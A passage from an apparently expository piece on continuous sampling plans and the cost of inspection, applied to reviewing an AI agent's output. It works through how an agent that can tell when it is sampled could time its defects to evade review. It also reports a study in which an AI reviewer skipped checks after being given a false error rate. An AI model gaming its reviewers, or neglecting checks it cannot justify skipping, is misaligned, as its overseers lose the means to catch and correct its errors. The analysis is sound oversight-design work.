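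Hryniewicz describes White's Nature as an omniscient "evil demon" who tries to outsmart the inspector, but the demon cannot know which unit the inspector will draw next. If it could, the plan would guarantee no useful limit on the share of defective output. For example, if a reviewer checked every tenth task, the demon could make that task good and the other nine bad. She would never find a defect, and 90% of the tasks she released would be defective.

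Drawing one task at random from each block of ten is safer, but once the check is made, the rest of the block is known to be unchecked. Derman and colleagues also studied this method, and the unrestricted limit is again 15%, provided that the quality of the block is settled before the draw. If the demon can watch the reviewer and adjust later tasks, it will deliver clean work until she has made her one check in the block, then only defective work until the next block. She would never find a defect, yet 45% of the released tasks would be defective (own calculation). She can prevent this by drawing only after all ten tasks are complete, or by deciding separately whether to check each task, with probability 1/10.

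A factory machine can't detect when its output is being inspected, so on a production line these precautions mainly guard against unlucky coincidences. They matter more if whoever does the work could notice when it is being reviewed, which a later section considers for AI agents.

### One sudden jump

According to Hryniewicz, critics often object that the conditions behind the unrestricted limit are hardly realistic. To reach the full 15%, the process has to turn bad exactly when screening ends and recover exactly when screening resumes. This timing is unlikely because most machines, and presumably most agents, have no information about which phase they are in.

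Many of the excess defects don't depend on such knowledge. If an agent alternates between 50 clean tasks and 20 defective ones, regardless of what the reviewer does, 11.3% of the released work is defective. This pattern is especially bad because the clean stretch exactly matches the clearance number. With 100 clean tasks between the bad runs, the figure falls to 6.6% (own calculation), which is still three times the AOQL. So 15% is probably too pessimistic for most streams, but that doesn't justify relying on 2.16%.

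Hillier proposed a measure for a more ordinary kind of trouble in 1964. In his model, which Hryniewicz summarises, the process runs at an acceptable error rate and then suddenly jumps to an unacceptable one. He asked how many more defects go out after the jump than the AOQL would allow. His average extra defectives limit (AEDL) is the smallest number for which

expected defects released among the next L units ≤ AEDL + L·AOQL,

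for every length L, every moment of the jump, and every pair of error rates before and after it.

For the running plan, the worst jump is to an error rate of 100% during the sampling phase. Among the next x tasks, an average of 9·(1 − 0.9ˣ) defects get through review, while the AOQL allows 0.0216·x. The gap is widest at about 36 tasks, when 8.8 defects have gotten through and the AOQL allows 0.8, so the AEDL is 8 defects (own calculation).

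Hillier's measure and the unrestricted limit both help in choosing i and f. The three plans below all have an AOQL of 2.16% (own calculation), so Dodge's limit gives no reason to prefer one to another.

| i | f | UAOQL | AEDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 27.5% | 9% | 2.3 defects |
| 50 | 10% | 15% | 8.0 defects |
| 100 | 1.84% | 35% | 48 defects |

The plan with i = 100 looked attractive for a good agent because the reviewer checks so little of its work, but the last two columns show its drawback. A reviewer who doubts that an agent's quality is stable is better off with a larger sampling fraction, even though she will review more while the agent does well.

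The AEDL covers a single jump in the error rate but not recurring trouble, for which the cycle length is the better guide. If the agent breaks down completely once every 500 tasks and otherwise makes no mistakes, 9 defects get through each time, or 1.8% of its work, which is still below the AOQL. If it breaks down every 200 tasks, the share is 4.5%. Defects that cluster by chance fall between these cases and a steady error rate, and statisticians studied them later.

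### Going back to the segment

Under Dodge's rules, a reviewer who draws one task from each block of ten and finds a defect then screens the tasks that follow. The other nine tasks in the block go out, although she now has good reason to suspect them. Derman and colleagues introduced two plans in 1959 that deal with those nine tasks. In CSP-4, the reviewer rejects the whole block in which she found the defect and then starts screening. In CSP-5, she inspects the rest of the block and corrects its defects before she moves on. CSP-5 makes more sense for agent tasks, since most of the other nine may be fine.

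This rules out the demon's best strategy. If all ten tasks in a segment are defective, the reviewer is certain to draw a defective one, and under CSP-5 she then corrects all ten. To get any defects through, the demon has to mix them with good tasks. Let x be the share of defective tasks in each segment during the sampling phase. The reviewer draws a defective task from a segment with probability x, so the phase lasts 1/x segments on average, and every segment except the last releases 10·x defects. An average cycle therefore releases 10·(1 − x) defects in 50 + 10/x tasks. The released share is highest when about three tasks in ten are defective. On average, 7 defects are then released in every 83 tasks, or 8.4%.

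The general formula, with c = i·f, is

UAOQL = (c + 2 − 2·√(c + 1))/c².

For CSP-4 the same formula applies with c = (i + 1)·f − 1, and the running plan's limit becomes 9.4% (own calculation). This is higher than for CSP-5 because the inspector throws away the good units in the rejected segment along with the bad, so the defects she missed earlier make up a larger share of what goes out.

Under statistical control, going back to the segment, as CSP-5 does, lowers the ordinary AOQL only from 2.16% to 2.07%, because a defect is then no evidence about the nine tasks around it. In the worst case it lowers the limit from 15% to 8.4% (own calculation). It requires nine extra reviews each time the reviewer finds a defect during sampling. It also causes a short delay, since no task in a block can go out until she has checked the one she drew. At 100 tasks a day, the agent takes about a tenth of a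 working day to fill a block. Bad tasks in earlier blocks, where she happened to draw a good one, have already gone out.

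## Gentler switching rules and the military standards, 1951 to today

CSP-4 and CSP-5 make the inspector do more after a defect. Most other changes to Dodge's original plan, CSP-1, made it more lenient. They responded to complaints about the rule that a single defect in the sampling phase sends the inspector back to checking everything, whether the process has broken down or made its first mistake in a month. Decrouez and Robinson mention this early criticism in *Bias-Corrected Estimation in Continuous Sampling Plans*. Hryniewicz calls the rule the plan's weakest point, because frequent changes in the amount of inspection are hard to organise.

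Under the running plan (i = 50, f = 1/10), an agent with a steady error rate of 1% triggers full inspection about once every two weeks. The reviewer then has to check 100 tasks a day instead of 10. At her usual pace, she would need at least a week to check the 50 clean tasks required to return to sampling, which the agent completes in half a day.

### Waiting for a second defect

Dodge and M. N. Torrey published two remedies in 1951. In the first, CSP-2, a reviewer who finds a defect while sampling goes on alert but keeps checking the same fraction f. She returns to full inspection only if she finds another defect among the next k tasks she checks. If all k pass, the alert ends, and the next defect starts a new one. Usually k equals i. Only checked tasks count towards k, so with k = 50 and f = 1/10, an alert can last 500 tasks, or a week.

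CSP-3 adds a precaution to CSP-2 by having the reviewer check all of the next four tasks after the first defect. If she finds a defect among them, she returns to full inspection at once. Otherwise, she continues on alert as in CSP-2.

Suppose the reviewer is in the sampling phase and checks every tenth task. Task 240 is defective, tasks 241 to 899 are clean, and tasks 900 to 920 are all defective. Under CSP-1, she checks every task from 241 to 290, then returns to sampling. Under the other two plans, with k = 50, she goes on alert until task 740. She then finds the defect in task 900, and her next step again depends on the plan (own calculation).

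| Plan | Tasks checked from 241 to 900 | Next step after task 900 | Defects released from 901 to 920 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSP-1 | 111 | full inspection from 901 | 0 |
| CSP-2 | 66 | alert; finds a defect in 910, full inspection from 911 | 9 |
| CSP-3 | 70 | checks 901, finds a defect, continues full inspection | 0 |

Here she happened to check the first bad task. Normally about 9 defects go out before she finds the first, whichever plan she uses. Under CSP-2, about 9 more then go out before she finds the second. CSP-3 prevents this if the agent has broken down completely, but it is less reliable against a partial failure. If one task in five is defective, the four extra checks find a defect only 59% of the time.

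With i and k both at 50, the more lenient rules raise the average outgoing quality limit (AOQL) from 2.16% to 2.86% for CSP-2 and to 2.74% for CSP-3. To lower it again, the reviewer needs a longer clean run before sampling. The table compares plans with f = 1/10 and AOQLs between 2.14% and 2.16%, with the unrestricted limit (UAOQL) in the last column (own calculation).

| Plan | i and k | Average cycle at p = 1% | AFI at p = 1% | AFI at p = 5% | Defects released after a jump to 20%, before full inspection | UAOQL |
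|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP-1 | i = 50 | 1,065 tasks | 16% | 59% | 9 | 15% |
| CSP-2 | 67 | 3,140 tasks | 13% | 64% | 18 | 21% |
| CSP-3 | 65 | 3,020 tasks | 13% | 64% | 13 | 20% |

Under the gentler rule, a good agent returns to full inspection about every six weeks instead of every two, and the reviewer checks slightly less overall. However, more defects get through when the agent suddenly gets worse. CSP-3 lets fewer through in an ordinary breakdown but helps little in the worst case, where the agent delivers four good tasks and then goes wrong again.

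CSP-2 also gives advance warning that a company may have to assemble a screening crew, which is why ASTM recommends it. If the error rate has jumped to 20%, the warning comes on average 50 tasks before full inspection, which gives the company half a working day to find more reviewers.

### Several levels of sampling

Lieberman and Solomon's multi-level plan of 1955 makes the change in workload more gradual. The reviewer starts by checking every task. After i clean tasks in a row, she checks only a fraction f of them. After another i checked tasks in a row are clean, she reduces the fraction to f², then to f³ in the same way, up to a chosen number of levels. Each time she finds a defect, she goes back one level. Dodge's plan is the version with a single level of sampling.

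With f = 1/10, the reviewer would check only one task in 1,000 at the third level, or one every two weeks. If every task became defective at that point, about 1,100 defects would go out before she returned to full inspection (own calculation). A multi-level plan therefore needs a much larger f. With f = 1/2, the levels are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and each defect she finds only doubles her workload.

The plan works as a random walk between levels. Let Q = qⁱ be the chance that i given tasks are all clean. At each level, the reviewer either completes i clean checks and moves on to lighter inspection, with probability Q, or finds a defect first and moves back, with probability 1 − Q. In the long run, each level gets r = Q/(1 − Q) times as many visits as the one before it. Visits take the same number of checks on average at every level, but at level j the agent completes 1/fʲ tasks for each check.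 For three levels of sampling, the average fraction inspected is therefore

AFI = (1 + r + r² + r³)/(1 + r/f + (r/f)² + (r/f)³).

If Q is above one half, the reviewer tends to move towards lighter inspection. With i = 27, Q is above one half when the error rate is below about 2.5%.

The drawback is that after a sudden deterioration in quality, the inspector has to find a defect at every level before she returns to full inspection. Derman, Littauer and Solomon addressed this in 1957 with "tightened" plans, which Hryniewicz describes. In MLP-T, the inspector returns straight to full inspection after any defect in the sampling phase. In MLP-r×1, she goes back r levels after a defect. MLP-r×s also lets her advance s levels at a time.

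The next table compares the running plan with two three-level plans whose AOQLs are about the same, 2.13% and 2.12% (own calculation). The error rate jumps to 20% while the reviewer is at the lightest level.

| Plan | i | Sampling fractions | AFI at p = 1% | AFI at p = 5% | Tasks until full inspection | Defects released by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP-1 | 50 | 1/10 | 16% | 59% | 50 | 9 |
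| Multi-level, one step back | 27 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 15% | 61% | 70 | 11 |
| Tightened (MLP-T) | 21 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 19% | 58% | 40 | 7 |

A plan with the same fractions that goes back two levels at a time would take 50 tasks and release 8 defects. The ordinary multi-level plan needs about as much checking as the running plan and reacts only a little more slowly, so it suits a company that mainly wants a steadier workload. MLP-T reacts fastest, but the reviewer checks more of a good agent's work and again faces a sudden jump to full inspection.

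More levels save more work, but they also raise the limit. For MLP-T with an unlimited number of levels, the AOQL has a simple formula:

AOQL = 1 − f^(1/i).

With f = 1/2 and i = 21, the limit is 3.2%. At any error rate below that, the reviewer spends more and more of her time at the lightest levels and eventually checks almost nothing, so nearly all the agent's defects go out. The limit is therefore the highest error rate at which inspection almost stops.

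Reaching the light levels can also take a long time. In 1972 Sackrowitz proposed using the length of the screening phase to choose the next sampling fraction. The reviewer can go directly to a lighter level if the first i tasks are all clean, but starts at the heaviest level if she needed more than i tasks. In Hryniewicz's account, one of these plans has the same averages as MLP-T when quality is stable. A second, which matches the ordinary multi-level plan, has rules too complicated to be very practical.

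### Counting defects and adding up runs

CSP-C, which Govindaraju and Kandasamy proposed in 2000, ends the sampling phase when the number of defects found exceeds a constant c. With c = 1, the reviewer returns to full inspection at the second defect, however long ago she found the first. This is simpler than CSP-2 because she doesn't have to time an alert period. But every defect stays in the count until the sampling phase ends, so even a very good agent eventually exceeds the limit. Using this rule in the running plan, with i still at 50, would raise the AOQL to about 2.8% (own calculation). In 2005, Balamurali and colleagues added an intermediate step. The inspector samples a larger fraction after a first critical number of defects and checks everything after a second.

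Belyaev's 1975 plan made screening stricter. A defect restarts the count and lengthens the clean run the inspector needs. If a reviewer requires 50 clean tasks and finds a defect at task 31, she now needs 69 in a row, the 19 still outstanding plus another 50. If the error rate is at least 1/i, where i is the original required run (2% for i = 50), she eventually has to check every task permanently. This gives strong protection against a mediocre process but doesn't reduce her workload.

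Bourke's CSP-CUSUM of 2002 looks at the number of clean checks between one defect and the next. CUSUM is short for cumulative sum, a running score that statisticians use to detect changes quickly. The designer chooses an acceptable error rate pₐ and an unacceptable one pᵣ, which together give a benchmark run length

b = ln(pᵣ/pₐ)/ln((1 − pₐ)/(1 − pᵣ)).

For 1% and 5%, b is about 39 clean checks. In the sampling phase, a run of clean checks shorter than b raises the score by the shortfall, and a longer run lowers it by the excess, but never below zero. Suppose the reviewer returns to full inspection when the score reaches 40. If she sees runs of 60, 20 and 15 clean checks, each ending in a defect, the score stays at 0, then rises to 19 and then to 43, so she returns at the third defect (own calculation). Under CSP-1, she would have returned at the first defect, and under CSP-2 with k = 50,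 at the second.

In screening, the score works in the opposite direction, so long runs of clean tasks add to it. An agent that completes 49 clean tasks and then makes a mistake gets no credit for them under CSP-1, but keeps a score of 10 under CSP-CUSUM.

CSP-SUM, which Bourke published in 2003, needs less arithmetic. The inspector adds the last two run lengths. She starts sampling when the sum rises above an upper limit and returns to full inspection when it falls below a lower one.

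Bourke compared plans by their average cycle length. In his examples, he took plans with the same AOQL and compared their shortest average cycle across all error rates. Hryniewicz reports that this minimum was much longer for CSP-CUSUM than for CSP-1 and CSP-2, and that CSP-SUM did only slightly worse than CSP-CUSUM. Dodge and Torrey's CSP-2 already roughly doubles the minimum, from 417 tasks for the running plan to about 870 with i = k = 67 (own calculation).

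If two plans have the same AOQL and one has a shortest cycle twice as long, that plan must release at least twice as many defects per cycle at its own worst error rate. The running plan releases 9, so a plan with the same AOQL and twice the shortest cycle would release at least 18. Cycle length measures how rarely a plan disturbs the reviewers, so a company should check separately how many bad tasks go out before the plan reacts.

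Beattie had already used cumulative sums in 1962. In his procedure, the inspector keeps sampling when the process appears bad, but sets the output aside instead of releasing it. Zimmer and Tai showed in 1980 that slightly modified versions of CSP-1 and CSP-2 are special cases of this procedure.

### From military handbooks to ASTM

The US Department of Defense issued its first standards on continuous sampling, the handbooks H-106 and H-107, in the 1950s. In the 1970s the American, British, Canadian and Australian armies developed a joint standard, QSTAG 340. The best-known successor to the handbooks was MIL-STD-1235. SQC Online's *Military Standard 1235C* dates the standard's three main versions to 1974, 1981 and 1988. The 1988 version has more than 300 pages, over 200 of them filled with curves that show how the plans perform.

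The standard includes CSP-1, CSP-2 and three other plans. One of these, CSP-F, is a version of CSP-1 for a run of known length. Each run begins with full inspection, which covers a larger share of a short run than of a long one, so the plan can use a smaller clearance number. For an AOQL of 0.018% with f = 1/10, ASTM's tables require 6,050 clean units in a row for a very long run but only 1,423 for a run of 2,001 to 3,000. ASTM also suggests CSP-F where inspection is so slow that a large clearance number would hold up production, as is likely with agent tasks that take an hour to review.

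CSP-T is a tightened plan with three levels, which use sampling fractions of f, f/2 and f/4. With f = 1/10, the lightest level samples one task in 40. If every task became defective at that level, an average of 39 defects would be released before the reviewer found one (own calculation). CSP-V keeps the sampling fraction fixed and reduces the clearance number after good results. ASTM recommends it where lighter sampling would only leave the inspector idle.

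The Department of Defense later intended *MIL-STD-1916* to replace the older sampling documents in contracts. *MIL-STD-1916* lists MIL-STD-1235 among the standards the department planned to cancel, and EverySpec's *MIL-STD-1235C, Military Standard* (1988) gives its status as cancelled. ASTM adopted the 1981 version of MIL-STD-1235 as E2819 in 2011 because many organisations around the world still used it, and reapproved it in 2021. E2819 keeps most of the original text.

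Choosing a plan starts with the number of units in a production interval, which can't be longer than a day. ASTM sorts the sampling fractions by this number. For 91 to 500 units, the smallest fraction it permits is 1/7. An agent that completes 100 tasks a day falls in this range, so it could not use the running plan's fraction of 1/10. The tables use an "acceptable quality level" only to label the plans, so the AOQL is the figure to compare. For an AOQL of 1.90%, f = 1/7 requires 47 clean units in a row and f = 1/10 requires 57.

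ASTM forbids CSP-2, CSP-T and CSP-V for critical defects, which can make a product dangerous to its users. When an inspector finds a critical defect, she also has to start full inspection from the unit right after the last clean sample, rather than the one after the defect, so she goes back over the units she skipped in between, much as under CSP-5. This division is sensible because a company can accept a slower reaction to clumsy code in exchange for a steadier workload, but can hardly accept a slower reaction to deleted customer data.

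### When screening drags on

If the process stays bad, none of the switching rules helps, and Dodge's CSP-1 keeps the inspector in full inspection indefinitely. R. B. Murphy of Bell Labs addressed this in 1958 in *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans*. He argued that CSP-1 was never meant for permanent inspection at a high rate, because checking everything doesn't by itself improve the process. His criterion triggers an alarm when a single period of full inspection exceeds a critical length.

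To find the critical length, the inspectors first choose the largest share of output they are willing to check in the long run. Murphy found 50% reasonable. Dodge's formula converts this share into an error rate, which is 4.3% for the running plan. The inspectors then set the critical length so that only 10% of screening phases exceed it at this error rate. For i = 50 and f = 1/10, Murphy's table gives 380 units, while the average screening phase at that error rate is 186 units.

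Depending on the situation, the inspector might respond to the alarm by notifying the customer's purchasing department or even by stopping inspection, which halts the purchase. Murphy saw no need to change the published AOQLs, since a suitable response should only improve quality. He acknowledged that an alarm based on the observed share of defects would be more sensitive, but he preferred a rule that only requires the inspector to count.

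ASTM has a similar rule, with a limit S for each plan. If the inspector finds a defect after she has screened S or more units without completing her clean run, the supplier must tell the customer and correct the production process. The customer may refuse further work until this is done. Full inspection then starts over. For f = 1/10 and i = 57, the closest match in ASTM's tables to the running plan, S is 221. The table shows how often each rule would interrupt a screening phase (own calculation).

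| Error rate p | Murphy's limit, i = 50 | ASTM's limit, i = 57 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 5% | 18% | 47% |
| 10% | 84% | 94% |

Both rules rarely interrupt the review of an agent with a 2% error rate and nearly always catch one with a 10% error rate. ASTM's rule acts sooner, but it also interrupts review more often when the error rate is between 2% and 10%.

A second rule covers poor screening. If a checking inspector finds a defect in units the screening crew has passed, the crew must restart its count of clean units and the supplier must improve the screening. After a second such defect in the same screening phase, the customer may suspend acceptance.

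Hryniewicz would go further in a new standard. Inspection would begin with sampling, a sequential test would decide when to start checking everything, and a process that remained bad would have to stop until someone found and removed the cause. A limit on screening matters especially for the reviewer in the example. At 50 checks a week, she would need more than four weeks to reach ASTM's limit and more than seven to reach Murphy's. ASTM requires the supplier to hold back the flow of work until the crew can begin full inspection, so the agent would have to slow down or pause well before she reached either limit.

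## Whether partial inspection ever pays, 1958 to 2026

Under Dodge's plan and all its successors, some of the work goes out unchecked. If a company knows its agent's error rate and the rate is stable, partial inspection is never the cheapest policy. The company would do better to check everything or nothing, depending on two costs.

Let k₁ be the cost of reviewing one task and k₂ the cost of releasing one defective task. The company pays k₁ for each task in the fraction inspected (AFI) and k₂ for each defect among the rest, so the expected cost per task is

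C = k₁·AFI + k₂·p·(1 − AFI) = k₂·p + (k₁ − k₂·p)·AFI.

For a fixed error rate p, this is a straight line in the AFI. The reviewer should check every task if p is above the break-even rate k₁/k₂, because each extra review then saves more than it costs, and she should check none if p is below it. At exactly k₁/k₂, it makes no difference how much she checks.

Quality engineers call this Deming's kp rule, after the statistician W. Edwards Deming. Baudin (2017) traces it to *Out of the Crisis* (1986), in which Deming denounced acceptance sampling because it wastes money and guarantees that some customers get defective products. According to Hryniewicz, statisticians first proved the all-or-nothing result for lots and later for continuous processes. Cassady, Maillart, Rehmert and Nachlas applied the rule to Dodge's plan in *Demonstrating Deming's kp Rule Using an Economic Model of the CSP-1* (2000).

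Suppose a review takes 5 minutes and a released defect takes 600 minutes to fix. The break-even defect rate is then 5/600, or 0.83%, about one defect in 120 tasks. The table gives the average review and repair time per task in minutes, with the running plan (i = 50, f = 1/10) in the last column (own calculation).

| Error rate p | No review | Full review | Running plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
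| 1% | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 2% | 12.0 | 5.0 | 10.4 |
| 5% | 30.0 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| 10% | 60.0 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

The running plan is not the cheapest option in any row. Its cost is an average of the other two options' costs, weighted by the fraction inspected, so it must lie between them. Changing i and f only moves it closer to one or the other.

The break-even rate changes somewhat under a more detailed cost model. Hryniewicz subtracts the cost of correcting a defect from k₂, because a company that finds a defect still has to pay for the repair. If a repair takes 30 minutes, the rate rises to 0.88%. If the reviewer misses 3 in 10 defects, each review prevents less damage and the rate rises to 1.2% (own calculation). In both cases, the best policy is still to review everything or nothing.

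The rule also assumes that the company can buy as much review as it wants. At a 2% error rate, each check takes 5 minutes and saves 12 on average, so all 500 of the agent's weekly tasks need checking. That takes about 42 hours, but the reviewer in the example has time for only 50 tasks. She should check all 50, and the company should add reviewers for the rest. Until it does, she inspects a tenth of the work only because she doesn't have time to check more.

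### If the error rate is unknown or changes

Deming's rule depends on a stable process. Papadakis examined several manufacturing cases in 1985 and called it critical to assume that the supplier monitors the process continuously with control charts and that nothing made while the process was out of control reaches the inspector. Deming had warned in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975) that statistical control is not the natural state of a manufacturing process. Workers achieve it by removing the special causes of variation one at a time. A company that has just started using an agent has probably not done this work, and it doesn't know p either.

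If p is unknown but constant, the reviewer has to learn it only once. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.83%, she needs 358 clean tasks in a row from the start, which takes more than seven weeks at 50 checks a week. An agent with an error rate of 0.5% is good enough to leave unchecked, but it would pass this test only 17% of the time (own calculation). Learning p therefore takes many checks, but it justifies only a trial period, not sampling a tenth of the work forever.

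Hryniewicz reached a similar result in 1988 for a stream of long segments whose quality varies randomly from one to the next. The cheapest plans had a large clearance number and a very small sampling fraction. He explains that the first screening phase tests whether the segment is better than the break-even rate. As in Deming's rule, further inspection is unnecessary if it is, and the inspector should screen the whole segment if it is not.

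The case for continued sampling is stronger if p can change without warning. Suppose the agent's error rate is usually 0.5% but rises to 10% for a tenth of its tasks. The table gives the average time lost per task, in minutes, when the higher rate lasts for 1,000 tasks after every 9,000 at the usual rate, and when it lasts for 100 after every 900 (own calculation).

| Policy | Bad stretches of 1,000 tasks | Bad stretches of 100 tasks |
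|---|---|---|
| No review | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Full review | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Running plan | 4.1 | 6.5 |

When the agent's bad stretches are long, the running plan beats both checking every task and checking none. The reviewer finds a defect about 100 tasks into a stretch and then checks most of the rest, so only about 12 of the stretch's 100 defects get out. Finding a defect helps only if the bad stretch continues afterwards, and short stretches have often ended before she reacts. In that case, more than half of the defects get out, and she then checks good work.

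Even with long stretches, the plan is far from perfect. A company that knew when each stretch would begin and end would review only the bad work, at an average of 3.2 minutes per task. Hryniewicz concludes that sampling can be optimal only if quality varies over time around the break-even rate. If the error rate moved between 2% and 10%, both above break-even, full review would always be best, and knowing the current rate would not help the reviewer.

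In 1952, Girshick and Rubin had already worked out the form of an optimal policy for such a case. In their model, as Hryniewicz describes it, a process starts in a good state and has a constant chance of switching to a bad one after each item. The inspector keeps a score of how strongly she suspects that the process has switched. The score rises with every item she skips, since the process may have switched in the meantime, and each inspection raises or lowers it depending on the result. She inspects nothing while the score is low, inspects the next item once it passes a first threshold, and stops the process for repair if it passes a second.

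In that model, the cheapest policy is to inspect occasionally to decide when to stop and repair the process. Dodge's reviewer instead responds to trouble by checking more, and the process may stay bad. Repair can save a lot of time. In the cost example, reducing the agent's steady error rate from 2% to 0.5% would cut the minimum time spent per task from 5 minutes to 3, saving almost 17 hours a week on 500 tasks. Deming hoped that manufacturers would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting everything. In several of the cases that Papadakis analysed, manufacturers failed to do so over a long period and had to keep inspecting everything indefinitely.

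### Letting costs set the plan

Dodge's method for choosing i and f starts from an acceptable AOQL, which does not measure what a review or a defect costs. According to Hryniewicz, Francis Anscombe was the first to use a cost model to find the best plan of Dodge's type, in 1958. He assumed that the process deteriorates after a certain number of items on average, and that its error rate is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and twice the break-even rate. He also required the inspector to check half of the items when the error rate equals the break-even rate.

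This last condition links the clearance number to the costs. Setting the AFI equal to one half at the break-even rate p_B gives

i = ln((1 − f)/f)/(−ln(1 − p_B)) ≈ (k₂/k₁)·ln(1/f − 1).

For f = 1/10 and the review time and defect damage in the example, i is about 263. A clearance number of 50 fits a released defect that does only about 116 minutes of damage, so the running plan is far too lenient for defects that do ten hours of damage. Its AOQL of 2.16% allows almost 13 minutes of damage per task, while reviewing everything would take 5 minutes per task. The plan with i = 263 has an AOQL of about 0.42% (own calculation).

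The other number, f, depends mainly on how often the process changes. A small f lets many defects through each time the agent gets worse, but frequent sampling costs more than it saves if that rarely happens. Anscombe's calculation therefore includes the average number of items before deterioration, which a company would have to guess for a new agent. With a break-even rate of 0.83%, his range of error rates ends at 1.67%, and a new agent could easily be worse than that.

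Other statisticians avoided guessing how likely each error rate is by using the minimax approach, which looks for the plan with the smallest worst-case regret. A plan's regret is the extra time per task it leads to, compared with the better of full review and no review at the same error rate. For the running plan, regret peaks at about 10.4 minutes per task, at an error rate of about 4.5%. With i = 263, it never exceeds about 0.6 minutes (own calculation). In 1986, Vogt gave a method for finding approximately minimax plans of Dodge's type under this kind of cost model.

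These regrets apply only to constant error rates, so they don't include the defects that get out after a sudden deterioration, which average 9 for both plans because f is the same. A larger clearance number also means more work for the reviewer after each defect. At an error rate of 0.5%, she would need to check about 547 tasks to get 263 clean ones in a row, but only 57 to get 50 in a row (own calculation). If she can do 50 checks a week, those 547 checks would take almost 11 weeks, after a single mistake by a good agent.

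All of these calculations require a price for a released defect. Deming doubted that anyone could put a dollar value on an unhappy customer and the resulting loss of business. He accepted that cost-benefit analysis had important uses, but guessed that if Japanese manufacturers had relied on it in 1949, they would have voted against learning statistical quality control.

Ludwig's minimax model of 1974 avoids this problem by setting a limit on the average outgoing quality and counting only the costs of inspection and repair, so a company doesn't have to price a released defect. But the limit the company chooses still implies some price. For example, if the error rate is 2% and each review takes 5 minutes, a company that reviews everything implicitly values a released defect at 250 minutes or more. Even a rough estimate of k₂ can therefore show whether an AOQL is sensible. Some defects are too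 costly for any limit on the average to be adequate, and a later section covers them.

### An AI reviewer that knew the costs

Few reviewers know either the cost of a defect or the error rate. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) gave both to an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and recorded how much it checked. The reviewer received draft briefs, each with nine figures from the accounts of three companies. Each draft contained either no errors or one planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups.

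The prompt set the time for a lookup at 3 minutes and the time lost to a released error at 10 hours. A full check of nine lookups therefore took 27 minutes, and the break-even error rate was 27/600, or 4.5%. In 120 of the study's 540 sessions, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate and varied it between groups of drafts. The reviewer made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of these reviews. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four cases. At 5%, just above break-even, it checked every figure in 54% of cases, and at 10% or more it always checked every figure.

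The reviewer switched between two extremes of checking, much as Deming's rule prescribes, although the average number of lookups rose smoothly with the error rate. At a 2% error rate, 20 reviews ended after at most one lookup, and the reviewer had written out the cost comparison in all 20.

However, all or nothing was not quite the best policy here. A single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors, because the reviewer often chose the suspicious figure first. At an error rate of 5%, one lookup would have saved about four minutes per draft compared with either extreme. Deming's rule applies when each extra review is worth as much as the last, which is true for randomly chosen tasks but not for successive checks within one task. It can therefore be worth checking every task briefly, even when thoroughly checking a random tenth of them would not be.

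The study covers one reviewer model, so its results are not direct evidence about people. The errors were artificial, and the model had the costs in its prompt, so it was partly following instructions. People who review an agent's work get tired and usually have to guess the costs.

Lijo also tested a prompt that gave the error rate as 3% when it was 30%. The reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 drafts and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the 40, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The false rate reduced checking by 21 minutes per draft, but the released errors added 135 minutes. A warning to treat the claimed record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and still checked nothing.

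Each review ran in a separate session, so the model could not learn from earlier drafts that the stated error rate was wrong. A reviewer who fully checked a random tenth of the same stream would find her first wrong figure after about 33 drafts on average (own calculation), regardless of the rate she had been told.

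## Short runs and clustered defects, 1977 to 1991

The running plan (i = 50, f = 1/10) has an average outgoing quality limit (AOQL) of 2.16%, but this average assumes a stream that never ends. Real streams end when a company retires an agent, replaces its model or closes a project after a few hundred tasks. The limit also assumes that defects are independent, although many processes go wrong for several units in a row. Between 1977 and 1991, statisticians worked out how Dodge's plan performs when each assumption fails.

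### The first few hundred tasks

Every run starts in screening, so the reviewer checks more of the early tasks than of the later ones. If the agent has a constant error rate of 4.1%, the worst case for the running plan, there is only a 12% chance that the first 50 tasks are all clean. On average, 0.42 defects get past her in the first 100 tasks, a fifth of what the AOQL allows (own calculation).

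Short runs require extra inspection. In 1977 Blackwell derived an approximate formula for the average fraction inspected (AFI) in a finite run. At an error rate of 1%, the reviewer checks about 26% of the first 500 tasks, compared with 15.5% in the long run (own calculation).

Grace Yang studied short runs with renewal theory, the mathematics of processes that repeatedly return to the same starting point. In Dodge's plan, this happens whenever the reviewer finds a defect in the sampling phase and goes back to full inspection. Let μ be the average number of tasks in a cycle and σ² the variance of that number. The average number of cycles she completes in the first N tasks is then about

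N/μ − ½·[1 − (σ² + μ)/μ²].

For each completed cycle, 9 defects get out on average. Multiplying by 9 and dividing by N gives the average outgoing quality (AOQ) of the run:

AOQ over N tasks ≈ 9/μ − (9/2N)·[1 − (σ² + μ)/μ²].

Yang's approximation takes this form for the running plan if the reviewer decides separately whether to check each task. The term 9/μ is Dodge's long-run value, and the rest corrects for the start. At an error rate of 4.1%, the correction is about 2.5 defects, regardless of the run's length. The released share is therefore about 1.7% over the first 500 tasks, 1.9% over the first 1,000 and 2.0% over the first 2,000 (own calculation).

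In *A Renewal-Process Approach to Continuous Sampling Plans* (1983), Yang found by simulation that the long-run AOQ greatly overestimates the released defects in short runs. In *Application of renewal theory to continuous sampling plans* (1985), she again found her approximation accurate enough for practical situations. Mayureesawan later simulated production lines of 200 to 15,000 units with error rates of 0.5%, 1% and 5%, and found that Dodge's formulas for AFI and AOQ were very good approximations from 2,000 units upwards. The agent in the example takes four weeks to complete 2,000 tasks.

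A company that knows how long a run will be can use a less demanding plan. *Minimum average fraction inspected for short-run CSP-1 plan* builds on Yang's approach to find the i and f that meet a chosen AOQL with the least inspection, given the run length and error rate. For a project of 500 tasks with f = 1/10, a clearance number of 41 instead of 50 is enough to keep the average outgoing error rate at or below 2.16% (own calculation). This holds only if the reviewer starts each project with full inspection, rather than carrying over the sampling phase from the last one.

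### A limit for one run

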